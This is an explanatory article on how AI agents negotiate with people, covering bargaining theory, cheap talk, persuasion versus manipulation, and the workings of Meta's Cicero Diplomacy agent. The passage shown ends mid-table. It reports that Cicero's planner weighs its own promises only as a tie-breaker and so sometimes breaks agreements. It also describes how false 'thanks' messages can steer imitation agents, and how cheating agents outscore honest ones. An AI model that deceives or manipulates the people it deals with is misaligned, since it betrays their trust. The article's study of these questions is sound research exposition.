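# How AI agents use persuasive language when they negotiate with people

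## Negotiation, persuasion and the game of Diplomacy

Negotiation is a conversation in which parties with partly conflicting interests look for an agreement that each of them prefers to walking away. Researchers have tried to build programs that do it since at least the 1980s, often using the board game Diplomacy as a test. For most of that time the programs exchanged coded proposals or played in silence. Newer ones write ordinary sentences, and one of them, Meta's Cicero, became in 2022 the first agent to play Diplomacy with people in free text at a human level. (An agent, in this field, is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal.)

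An agent negotiating with a person has to decide what to propose and how to word it. Bargaining theory provides most of the terms for describing the proposal, and the economics of communication explains why wording it is harder than it looks.

### What a deal is worth

Suppose a buyer wants a desk that another shop sells for $56, so the buyer will pay at most $56. Supplying the desk costs the seller $20, so the seller will accept no less than $20. Each party's fallback is called its BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The buyer can go to the other shop, and the seller can decline to sell. A party's BATNA determines its private limit, the worst price it would accept, and neither side normally knows the other's limit.

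Prices between the two limits form the zone of possible agreement. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on business-school bargaining exercises, excludes the limits themselves because a party who gains nothing from a deal may well prefer to avoid the effort and risk of making it. If the seller's cost were $60, the zone would be empty and the right result would be no deal.

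A party's surplus is what it gains beyond its BATNA. At a price of $30, the buyer's surplus is $56 − $30 = $26 and the seller's is $30 − $20 = $10. The total is $36, and the buyer gets about 72% of it. At $45, the buyer would get $11 and the seller $25, and the total would still be $36. While the parties discuss only the price, they are dividing a fixed sum, which negotiation teachers call claiming value.

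Creating value means making the total larger, which requires something to trade besides price. Suppose delivery tomorrow is worth $9 to the buyer and costs the seller $4. A deal at $36 with delivery gives the buyer 56 + 9 − 36 = $29 and the seller 36 − 20 − 4 = $12. Both do better than they did at $30 without delivery, because the total rises from $36 to $41. But they will find this deal only if one of them mentions delivery, and a buyer who shows how much it matters invites the seller to charge for it. Job negotiations over salary, start date and location have the same structure with more terms.

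### The offer and the words around it

An offer is the set of terms that takes effect if the other side accepts, such as $30 with collection today. A buyer can send only those terms, or add that the desktop has a scratch or that a friend paid $28 for one last month. The terms are the same in each message, so if one succeeds where another fails, the difference is due to the wording.

A good bargaining result is weak evidence of persuasive skill, because a buyer who gets 72% of the surplus may have done so just by opening at a shrewd price. To isolate the effect of the words, an experimenter has to hold the offer fixed and vary the message.

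Words leave the desk and the bank balances as they were, but they can change several things in the listener's head:

- beliefs about facts, such as the condition of the desk or the price in the other shop;
- beliefs about what the speaker will do next ("above $35 I'm leaving");
- the listener's view of their own interests, as when a buyer points out that the desk is taking up space the seller could use for something that sells faster;
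- trust, which decides how much the speaker's next sentence will count.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that when negotiators discuss only price, most of their persuasive moves rely on claims about costs, urgency and outside price quotes that the other side cannot verify.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it binds nobody and doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs. It can still matter a great deal, because the listener may act on it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) work out when the listener should. In their example, a company, Rayco, wants to hire a candidate, Sally, for one of two jobs. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco initially thinks the two are equally likely. In each cell below, the first number is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

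| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, if hard work would only stress her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, if she wants the better-paid job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally would find the demanding job stressful when her ability is low, lying would put her in the wrong job and leave her worse off, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will say "my ability is high" whether or not it is true, and Rayco learns nothing from it. Rayco still considers high and low ability equally likely, so the demanding job is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 to it and the undemanding job ½ × 3 = 1.5, and it offers her the undemanding one. An able Sally then gets 0 even though she told the truth. If Rayco had been able to believe her, she would have got 2 and Rayco 1.

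The desk buyer who says "I can't go above $32" is in the same position. A buyer whose limit is $32 would say it, and so would a buyer whose limit is $56. This is the basic reason self-interested speakers are hard to believe, and it hurts honest speakers as well as liars.

Most real cases lie between the extremes. Farrell and Rabin describe a variant of a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which Sally would like Rayco to overrate her a little, but not so much that she gets a job she cannot handle. Rayco cannot trust precise claims from her, because she would exaggerate each one slightly, but it may be able to trust vague ones. If Rayco will believe only one of a few broad descriptions of her, the next one up may overstate her ability by more than she wants. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer her claims have to be. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and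 Entry*, found a similar limit when the parties talk about what they will do. Cheap talk helped them to coordinate in part, but never completely once there was even a small conflict between them.

The theory doesn't require listeners to take words at face value. A speaker could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, and a listener who knew the code would understand. The listener could also ignore everything the speaker said, and then it wouldn't matter which words the speaker chose. Farrell and Rabin think real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than the theory predicts, which leaves room for persuasion and for its abuse.

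### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is using a message to change what a listener believes or does, whether by fair methods or unfair ones. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word in this broad sense in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which works through threats or incentives that the target cannot resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the listener's decision-making. Deception, which they treat as a special case of manipulation, gives the listener a false belief.

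A buyer in the desk shop who points to a real scratch is using rational persuasion, and one who invents a rival quote is using deception. A buyer who uses the seller's guilt about an earlier late delivery may be manipulating the seller without creating any false belief.

Writers use "persuasion" in different senses. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. This narrower sense is closer to what many people mean when they use the word as praise. However, it is hard to apply to experiments that record only whether people changed their minds, because their results don't separate deception, such as inventing a quote, from honest reasons, such as pointing out a real scratch.

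El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, might cite sound evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Another difficulty is that one standard account of manipulation requires the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly, so anyone applying it to a language model would first have to decide whether the model intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this question by defining manipulative outputs by how the text is likely to affect its reader.

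### The rules of Diplomacy

Diplomacy suits research on these questions because players talk freely and then write down exactly what they will do. According to Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player may keep one army or fleet for each centre they control. The first to control 18 wins, though the survivors can also agree to share a draw. Countries are assigned at random, but nothing else depends on luck, and the game uses no dice or cards.

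Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn. Both begin with talks, which last half an hour on the first turn of the game and fifteen minutes on later ones. Players can talk privately in pairs, make any promise, spread rumours or threaten, and nothing they say is binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before acting on it. Supply centres change hands only after the fall turn.

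All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. If two units of equal strength try to enter the same empty province, both stay where they were. Progress depends on the support order, in which a unit gives up its own move to add its strength to another unit's, so that two units beat one and three beat two. A unit may support another player's unit, and since every player starts with only three or four units, this help matters a lot. But the support has to match the supported unit's order exactly. An army told to support a move into Silesia adds nothing if its partner moves to Tyrolia instead.

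### A turn decided by a promise

One of the rulebook's diagrams shows a French army in Marseilles attacking a German army in Burgundy with the support of a second French army in Gascony. If the army in Gascony belonged to the English player instead, the French player would have to negotiate for its support. In spring, the English player might urge the French player to attack Burgundy and promise to support the attack, while the German army holds its ground.

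| | English army supports the attack | English army holds |
|---|---|---|
| French army attacks Burgundy | Two against one: the French army moves in and the German army must retreat | One against one: nothing moves |
| French army stays in Marseilles | The support matches no move and fails | Nothing moves |

The attack works in only one of the four cells, and reaching it takes a promise that the English player keeps and the French player believes. The German player, meanwhile, has the same fifteen minutes to talk the English player out of it. (A German army in Paris would offer another remedy. By attacking Gascony it would cut the support, even if the attack itself failed.)

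To decide whether to believe the offer, the French player should ask Farrell and Rabin's question about the speaker's motives. The answer is worrying here because Marseilles is a supply centre, it borders Gascony, and a successful attack on Burgundy leaves it empty. The English player may keep the promise exactly in spring and still move into Marseilles in the fall.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to measure what happens in situations like this. A player breaks a commitment by saying they will make a move and then not making it, which anyone can check by comparing messages with orders. A broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie, since the player may have changed plans or blundered. A lie requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, so the researchers asked human players to mark their own messages. Deception also includes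 misleading rivals without saying anything untrue, as some top players do, and the spring promise about Burgundy could be an example. To measure persuasion, the researchers collected the orders that players had planned before the talks. If the French player had planned to send the army to Spain but sent it to Burgundy at the English player's suggestion, that counts as persuasion.

Promises in Diplomacy are somewhat credible because the same seven people meet again next turn. Renegade Game Studios, in a 2023 quick-start guide to the game, warns that players who lie consistently end up without willing allies. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested this idea on agents that exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. Agents able to make binding contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate.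 When the contracts were not binding, even simple cheats won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their word. But when most of the agents retaliated against contract-breakers, simple cheats won less often than the honest agents. A cheat tuned to these conditions did best by breaking its agreements very rarely, and it still had a slight advantage over the honest agents.

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted human players' messages from online games into eight tactics. Three concern the game itself: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, and reasoning. The other five are rapport, apologies, compliments, reassurance and personal thoughts, which work mainly on trust. Players who used any of the eight in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations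 from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves. The correlations are modest, and causation could run either way, since a player who already has a willing ally has more to discuss.

### Terms from machine learning

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to estimate how likely each possible next word is. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and repeating. This process does not by itself ensure that the moves or prices it proposes are good.

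A policy gives a probability for each action a player might take in a given situation. For the French player, it might put 60% on attacking Burgundy, 30% on moving to Spain, and the rest on other orders. A program needs this guide in Diplomacy because, by Kramár and colleagues' count, each turn has at least 10²¹ legal combinations of orders, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves in chess. A value function estimates how well a player will do from a given position, for instance as a probability of winning, so that a program can compare two plans without playing both out.

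Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. The score could be a win at Diplomacy or the dollars saved when bargaining for a desk. In self-play, the agent practices against copies of itself, so it can play as many games as the computers can run. This can work very well for moves on a board, but it is riskier for language, because two copies that only talk to each other can drift into a code that works for them but that a person would not understand.

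## How Cicero's planner chooses what to propose

Cicero negotiates using a planner, which decides which moves to make and which to ask for, and a language model, which turns the plan into a message. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described the system. Language models have improved greatly since then, but the planner is less outdated. *DipLLM* (2025), which presents a later Diplomacy agent, still describes the planner's core algorithm as a typical way to search for good moves.

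The planner mostly predicts what the other six players will do, because it needs those predictions to evaluate its own moves. A supported attack, for example, fails if the supporter does something else.

### Why self-play alone fails with people

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play with enough computing power will find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating, because there are many ways to cooperate and people use only some of them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Cars that had only met each other could settle on any consistent rule about who goes first, but the rule would stop working when they met a human driver. *Mastering the Game of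 No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that language is an even clearer case, because self-play can produce a private code.

The problem appears even when players can't talk. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play a silent version of Diplomacy, using self-play and no human data. In a two-player variant, DORA took 78% of the points against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, where equally good players would average 14.3% of the points, a single DORA scored only 11% against six copies of an older bot that had learned from human games. DORA was not a weak player, since one copy of the older bot scored just 1.1% against six DORAs. But it had learned to play well with copies of itself. When the researchers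 trained DORA again from a different random start, each version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

The support rule explains much of this. If two players want to attack a third, they have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works, but only if both players choose the same one.

### Why copying people is not enough

An alternative is to train a program on records of human games to predict the orders a player will give, based on the board and the conversation so far. Cicero's developers had records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included messages. But agents that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they imitate, as Jacob and colleagues note of chess and Go.

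Imitation also makes an agent easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) shows a position in which the imitation model gives a 94% probability that England will ship an army to Norway. Russia would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, so it sends England a message thanking it for agreeing to go there, although England has not agreed. The imitation model then gives Belgium a probability of 85%.

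According to the researchers, players in the human games usually sent such thanks after a real agreement. The agreement caused both the thanks and the move, but the model learned only that the two go together. Anyone who noticed this could steer a purely imitative agent by thanking it for favours it had never promised.

### piKL: balancing self-interest and habit

Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL, combines the two approaches. It starts from the imitation model's prediction, called the anchor policy, and shifts it towards moves that would serve the player's interests. To do this, it assumes that each player is trying to maximise

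U = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy and τ is the anchor policy. An action in Diplomacy is a set of orders for all of a player's units. The term u(π) is the score the player can expect from that policy, given what the others are likely to do. In Cicero's games, a player's score is proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold at the end. The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the average is about 0.143.

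KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy departs from the anchor. It is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability under π multiplied by the natural logarithm of π/τ for that action. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets how heavily the planner penalizes departures from the anchor.

If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, the policy that maximises U has a simple form:

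π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Each action's probability is the value of the right-hand side for that action divided by the total for all actions, so the probabilities add up to 1.

In another version of the earlier example, Cicero plays France and asks the English army in Gascony for support against Burgundy. An English fleet on the south coast of Spain could help the army capture Marseilles instead. The English player's expected score would be 0.30 for supporting Cicero and 0.35 for attacking Marseilles. Before any talk, the probability of support under the anchor is 0.4, and λ is 0.1.

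- Support: 0.4 × exp(0.30/0.1) = 0.4 × 20.1 = 8.0
- Attack: 0.6 × exp(0.35/0.1) = 0.6 × 33.1 = 19.9

The predicted probability of support is 8.0/(8.0 + 19.9), or about 29%. It is lower than the anchor's 40% because attacking pays better.

Now suppose Cicero proposes an alliance against Germany, and in the human games players usually helped after a message like this. The anchor probability of support rises to 0.7. The weights become 14.1 for support and 9.9 for attack, which raises predicted support to about 59%. The board and the two scores stay the same, so the message changes the prediction only through the anchor.

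The formula for U shows why 59% is the best compromise under these assumptions. The English player would have an expected score of 0.315 and no penalty by following the new anchor. Always attacking would raise the score to 0.35 but incur a penalty of 0.12, leaving 0.23. The 59% policy has an expected score of 0.321 and a penalty of 0.003, leaving 0.318.

The effect of the same message depends heavily on λ:

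| λ | Predicted support before the message (anchor 0.4) | Predicted support after it (anchor 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 36% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 59% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

When λ is large, the prediction stays close to what people usually do after such a conversation, but when it is small, self-interest outweighs the conversation. At λ = 0.02, the message still triples the chance of support, but an attack remains far more likely. Equivalently, an advantage of λ in expected score multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by e, or about 2.7.

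### Reaching a prediction in rounds

The English player's scores were fixed in the example, but they depend on what Cicero does. If the English player seems likely to attack Marseilles, Cicero may defend it, which makes attacking worth less. Support then becomes more likely, which makes it safer for Cicero to leave Marseilles, and so on.

piKL deals with this by repeating the calculation. In each round it works out every action's expected score against the current predictions for the other players, applies the formula, and averages the result with those of all earlier rounds. If three rounds give probabilities of support of 59%, 41% and 47%, the running prediction goes from 59% to 50% to 49%. Each new round counts for less, so the predictions settle down instead of swinging back and forth. Jacob and colleagues proved that they approach an equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the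 best available given the others' policies and the cost of leaving the anchor. They also proved a limit on how far a policy can end up from its anchor, and doubling λ halves that limit.

The compromise worked in silent Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% better than a search with no anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. DORA predicted only 29.1% of orders correctly.

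Because some people stick to what they said and others take any advantage, Cicero uses six values of λ instead of one. They are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3, and Cicero treats each as a type of player it might be facing. In the example above, averaging over the six types while keeping the scores fixed gives a 13% chance of support before the message and 26% after it. The real system also multiplies every λ by ten on the first turn and raises them all when the position is volatile, on the theory that people then pay less attention to small differences in value. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a similar range of λ values to model people of different skill levels.

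An agent can also use a range of λ values to predict other players and a low one to choose its own moves. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in the silent game with an agent called Diplodocus. In a tournament with 62 human players, one version had an average score of 27% and ranked first of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but it was clearly better suited than DORA to playing with people.

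### Where the values come from

The scores in these calculations come from Cicero's value function, which takes the board and recent orders as input. Human games alone are a poor basis for training it, because there were only about 100,000 final results to learn from, and the result of a whole game is weak evidence of how good one position in the middle was. Self-play can supply many more games, but if the agents drift away from human habits, they will learn what a position is worth to players like DORA rather than to people.

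Cicero's developers solved this by keeping the anchor during self-play. On each turn, the training program calculated policies for all seven players using a version of the piKL formula with λ = 0.03. It picked moves from those policies, played them, and adjusted its estimate of the old position's value towards the value it expected one turn later. The anchor came from human games and stayed fixed, so small departures from human play could not build up into new conventions.

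These practice games included no conversation, because simulating it would have taken a very large amount of computation. But conversation had still influenced the moves in the human records. If a French army tends to enter the Ruhr exactly when a German army supports it there, the two players have probably talked. The developers therefore trained an anchor on the joint actions of all seven players, which preserved such patterns.

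Brown and colleagues report that an agent using this value function scored 55% against six opponents that coordinated with each other, compared with 47% for an agent trained as if players acted independently. Against a mixed group of agents that did act independently, the first agent scored 22% and the second 26%. In simulated games with messages, replacing Cicero's value function with one trained only on human games cut its score against six imitation agents from 32.0% to 25.8%.

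### Predicting players who talk in private

Diplomacy players negotiate in pairs, so each knows only part of what has been said. Running piKL for all seven players at once would ignore this. If Cicero, playing Italy, had told Austria that it would move to Venice, the calculation would let France respond to a plan it had never heard about. It would also miss agreements between other players. France and Germany might have arranged a joint move into either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero would not know which.

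Cicero makes a separate prediction for each opponent to avoid leaking one player's secrets to another. For England, for example, it builds anchors for itself and England from the board, recent orders and the conversation between the two. It considers up to 35 possible actions for each side and runs 256 rounds of piKL. In each round, a faster model from the self-play training fills in plausible moves for the other five players.

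The resulting six predictions are independent of one another, so Cicero still has to account for coordination between players who may have made a deal. It draws 1,000 combinations of moves from the six predictions and gives more weight to combinations that fit together. This lets it expect two players to choose the same province without knowing which one. Suppose France and Germany each choose the Ruhr half the time and Munich half the time. If their choices were independent, they would match 50% of the time. If the self-play model instead predicts that they match 90% of the time, each matching pair has a probability of 0.45 rather than 0.25, so Cicero multiplies its weight by 1.8. Each mismatched pair has a probability of 0.05 rather than 0.25, so its weight is multiplied by 0.2.

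### Choosing Cicero's own move

With these predictions in place, Cicero picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · ln τ(a)

where u(a) is its own expected score and τ(a) is the probability that a person in its position, having had the same conversations, would play a. For this step λ is only 0.003.

Suppose that after a friendly exchange with England, the anchor gives a 60% probability to the move Cicero discussed and 5% to a surprise attack on England. At λ = 0.003, the anchor term gives the discussed move an advantage of 0.003 × ln(0.60/0.05), or about 0.0075, which is about a twentieth of an average player's score. Cicero will therefore attack if its expected score from attacking is higher by more than that. At λ = 0.1, the expected score would have to be about 0.25 higher.

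Cicero's past messages serve mostly as a tie-breaker when it chooses a move. Brown and colleagues say that the agent prefers to be consistent with its conversations when several actions have similar values. The developers wanted conversation to weigh more in Cicero's predictions about other people than in its own choices, so that it could depart from the typical human move when that move was poor. Cicero also recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version. A promise made early in the turn can therefore conflict with the final plan, which helps to explain the broken agreements that *AI Deception* (2023) documents.

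### Choosing what to ask for

Cicero also needs an action to suggest to the listener. People would refuse absurd requests and might stop trusting it, so it first draws up a shortlist of plausible actions. An action qualifies if both the piKL prediction for the listener and a separate model of the plans people tend to discuss in such conversations give it at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely action. From the shortlist, Cicero picks the action that gives it the highest expected score, assuming it carries out its own planned move.

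Here is how that might work with the English player, using invented numbers and a wider set of options:

| English action | piKL prediction | Model of what people discuss | Cicero's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Marseilles | 45% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Support the attack on Burgundy, keep the fleet in Spain | 40% | 50% | 0.21 |
| Hold with both units | 13% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Support the attack and move the fleet out of Spain | 2% | 20% | 0.24 |

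The cut-offs are 4.5% for the piKL prediction and 5% for the other model. Cicero would gain most if the English player supported the attack and also left Spain open, but the piKL prediction for this is only 2%, which is below the cut-off. The other three actions qualify, and Cicero would gain most from the one where England supports the attack and keeps its fleet where it is. Cicero asks for that, even though it predicts that an attack on Marseilles is slightly more likely.

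Since the piKL prediction mixes several types of player, an action can be shortlisted because the conversation makes it likely or because it would benefit the listener. Cicero can therefore suggest a good move that the listener has not considered. At this stage it chooses only the content of a proposal, not the wording. The chosen pair of actions, one for each side, becomes the main part of the intent that guides the language model.

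### How a reply changes the plan

In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, though both would do better to stop. Cicero has just proposed a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers gave the planner three alternative replies to this proposal.

| England's reply | Planner's assessment | Cicero's plan |
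|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | England will withdraw, with a probability of 85% | Withdraw the fleet and start moving armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because Cicero has been fighting England all game | England will attack, with a probability of about 90% | Attack Edinburgh with the fleet and keep the armies on the coast to defend |
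| Agrees to leave the Channel if Cicero moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving both places would make Cicero too vulnerable | Withdraw the fleet but keep the armies on the coast |

The board is the same in all three cases, so the differences in Cicero's plan come from the replies. The third reply sounds as friendly as the first, and an agent that only imitated people might agree to its request. Cicero's planner compares the requested moves with the alternatives and finds that the requested moves would weaken Cicero's position too much. Cicero still withdraws the fleet, so it doesn't treat the reply as a declaration of war.

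Conversation also affected Cicero's orders in its league games against people. Brown and colleagues compared the orders it gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. They counted how often a support order between Cicero and another player matched a move the supported player made. Talking raised the number from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players in the same games coordinated more, at 3.5 per game.

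### What Cicero does about lies

Cicero's developers used a rough lie detector to prepare training data, but Cicero has none during play. The detector estimated how likely the following turn's messages were to include a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The developers then removed the most suspicious 5% of turns from the data for the model that labels messages with intents.

Cicero uses piKL to predict whether people will do what they say. A promise raises the anchor probability of the promised move, and the value function estimates whether keeping the promise would benefit the player who made it. This is close to Farrell and Rabin's question about why a speaker would want to be believed. Suppose the English player promises support, the anchor probability of support is 0.7, and λ is 0.02. If attacking is worth 0.35 to the English player and supporting is worth 0.30, Cicero estimates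 a 16% chance of support. If attacking is worth only 0.25, the estimate rises to about 97%.

The same calculation keeps Russia's false thanks from misleading Cicero. The message still leads the imitation model to predict that England will move to Belgium, but the planner also accounts for what that move would be worth to England. Brown and colleagues report that planning removes the weakness.

Cicero's planner accounts for how a conversation affects the current turn's moves, but, as its developers acknowledge, it does not model how its messages might affect its relationships later in the game. The value function doesn't take messages as input, so if Cicero breaks a promise, the lost trust doesn't affect the calculation unless the damage shows up on the board. An opponent could also keep a series of small promises to set up a large betrayal, and the planner would have no explicit way to anticipate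 it.

Later researchers used Cicero's value function to build the detector it lacked. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, calculate three quantities for each proposal. In the case of an English player who promises to support a French attack on Burgundy, they are:

- bait: how much the French player would gain by accepting, if the promise were true;
- switch: how much worse off the French player would be, having accepted, if the English player did something else;
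- edge: how much the English player would gain if the French player accepted while the English player followed a different plan.

A classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. About 95% of the messages it flagged were lies, but it caught only 24% of the lies. The researchers also asked Llama 3.1, a language model, to judge the messages directly. It caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and more than 90% of those were not lies.

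Cicero's value function can therefore expose some lies very reliably, but only if they involve specific moves. Of the 61 lies that the detector missed, 41 were statements such as false excuses and insincere expressions of loyalty, which contained no proposal for it to evaluate.

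## How a chosen plan becomes a message

After Cicero's planner has chosen an action for Cicero and one for the listener, a language model has to turn them into a message that a person would want to answer. Researchers had separated planning from writing several years earlier, in programs that haggled over used goods, and the reasons for the separation are easier to see in those programs.

### Separating the offer from the sentence

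A network that writes bargaining messages word by word has to learn at the same time what to offer and how to phrase it. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that one such network gave in too easily. It had learned from 6,682 conversations in which paid workers haggled over items from real Craigslist listings. Phrases like "deal" and "I can do that" are common in such conversations, and the network used them readily. In one test it bid $52 for a $60 fitness tracker, then accepted $60 as soon as the seller repeated the price.

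Their alternative has three parts:

- a parser, which uses simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a code such as propose(price=150);
- a manager, which sees only the earlier codes and the details of the item, and picks the next code, such as counter(price=245);
- a generator, which finds a message that a person once wrote for the same purpose in a similar context, and inserts the new price.

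The codes leave out a lot. In one of the human conversations, a buyer bid $150 for a television, and the seller asked for $245 and offered free delivery. The code for the seller's reply is counter(245), which omits the delivery offer, even though the buyer later made delivery part of the final deal. A manager that works with these codes cannot trade delivery against price. Delivery will come up only if the generator happens to pick a sentence that mentions it.

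Developers can change the strategy without changing the language. He et al. tested several strategies on people, who rated how much their partner seemed like a reasonable human. In the price column below, 1 means the program got its target price, and 0 means a price halfway between the two sides' targets.

| Who or what negotiated | Human-likeness (1–5) | Price in completed deals | Conversations ending in a deal |
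|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |
| Word-by-word network, imitating people | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Manager imitating people | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Manager imitating people, with prices set by a rule | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Word-by-word network, trained for its own gain | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Manager trained for its own gain | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

Both programs trained for their own gain rarely made a deal, though they got their full target price when they did. The word-by-word network ended up repeating stock phrases, and three sentences made up 82% of its messages. The manager's messages stayed readable because people had written them, but it did not move from its price. It had trained against a simulated partner that often agreed after a few rounds of insistence, whereas real people got annoyed. A simple rule of splitting the difference when making a counter-offer did better.

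He and colleagues wrote their codes by hand. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, had a network learn them, in a game where two players divide books, hats and balls. The network sorted messages into 50 types according to what happened next in the conversation and what deal the players were heading for. "I want the hat" and an offer to give up everything except the hat could belong to the same type, even though they share few words. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the choice of type without changing the part of the program that wrote the sentences. The program's average score against people rose from 5.4 to 6.3, while people's rating of its language fell only slightly, from 3.68 to 3.60 out of 5.

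### Labelling human messages with intents

Lewis later worked on Cicero, which also defines a message by its consequences. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the actions its sender and recipient would most likely take, on this turn and the next few, if neither wrote anything more. An intent is therefore a list of orders for two players, which a planner can produce.

To learn to write from intents, the language model needed examples of messages paired with the intents behind them. The human games contained 12.9 million messages, but nobody had recorded what each one was meant to achieve. The orders the two players eventually gave can't reliably serve as labels, because the sender may have been lying or the plan may have changed later in the turn.

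One of the paper's diagrams shows the second problem. England offers its North Sea fleet to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move. Labeling England's first message with the final orders would pair it with an attack on Holland that nobody had yet mentioned. A language model trained on many such pairs would learn that the intent is a poor guide to what it should write.

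The developers therefore trained a second model to predict orders from a conversation, and used its predictions as labels. They handled changes of plan by cutting the conversation off at the message being labelled. They added an invented message from each player confirming that the orders were in, so that the model would treat the latest proposal as settled. England's first message gets the label "the fleet supports Belgium, and the army there holds", and its later one gets the attack on Holland. To deal with lies, they trained the labelling model only on turns that had passed their rough lie detector.

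Bakhtin and colleagues checked the labels against 194 messages they had labelled by hand. The simplest version of the model included the right orders for 77% of them. Starting from a model that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, and adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%. Using the lie detector to restrict the data to apparently truthful turns raised it to 97%, a gain of about eight messages. The 97% measures only whether a label fits the content of a message, so a lie gets a correct label if the label describes what the liar promised.

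### Writing from an intent

Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is tiny by current standards. It trained first on general internet text and then on the Diplomacy messages. It learned to predict each message from the board, the recent orders, the intent and the sender's conversations with all six other players. During a game, the planner supplies the intent instead.

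The training data also included the sender's rating, in five bands. Cicero always sets this to the top band, roughly the best 20% of players, so that it imitates strong players. It has no conversation to continue when it writes its first message in a game, so the developers gave it sample openings by expert players whose style it could copy. Raters preferred the results in 73% of cases.

Cicero's part of the intent is the move it currently plans to make. Bakhtin and colleagues chose this rule because it helps Cicero coordinate with allies, but they note two drawbacks. It can reveal an attack to its victim, and it can lead the language model to make mistakes, because people rarely announce hostile plans and the training data therefore has few examples. The listener's part is the request that the planner selected. For later turns, a model that imitates people fills in the orders for both sides.

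The paper shows how much the intent matters by giving the language model three different intents in the same position, with Cicero playing England.

| Intent | Message to France | Message to Germany | Message to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship an army to Belgium with French and German help, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and argues that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help against Denmark next year |
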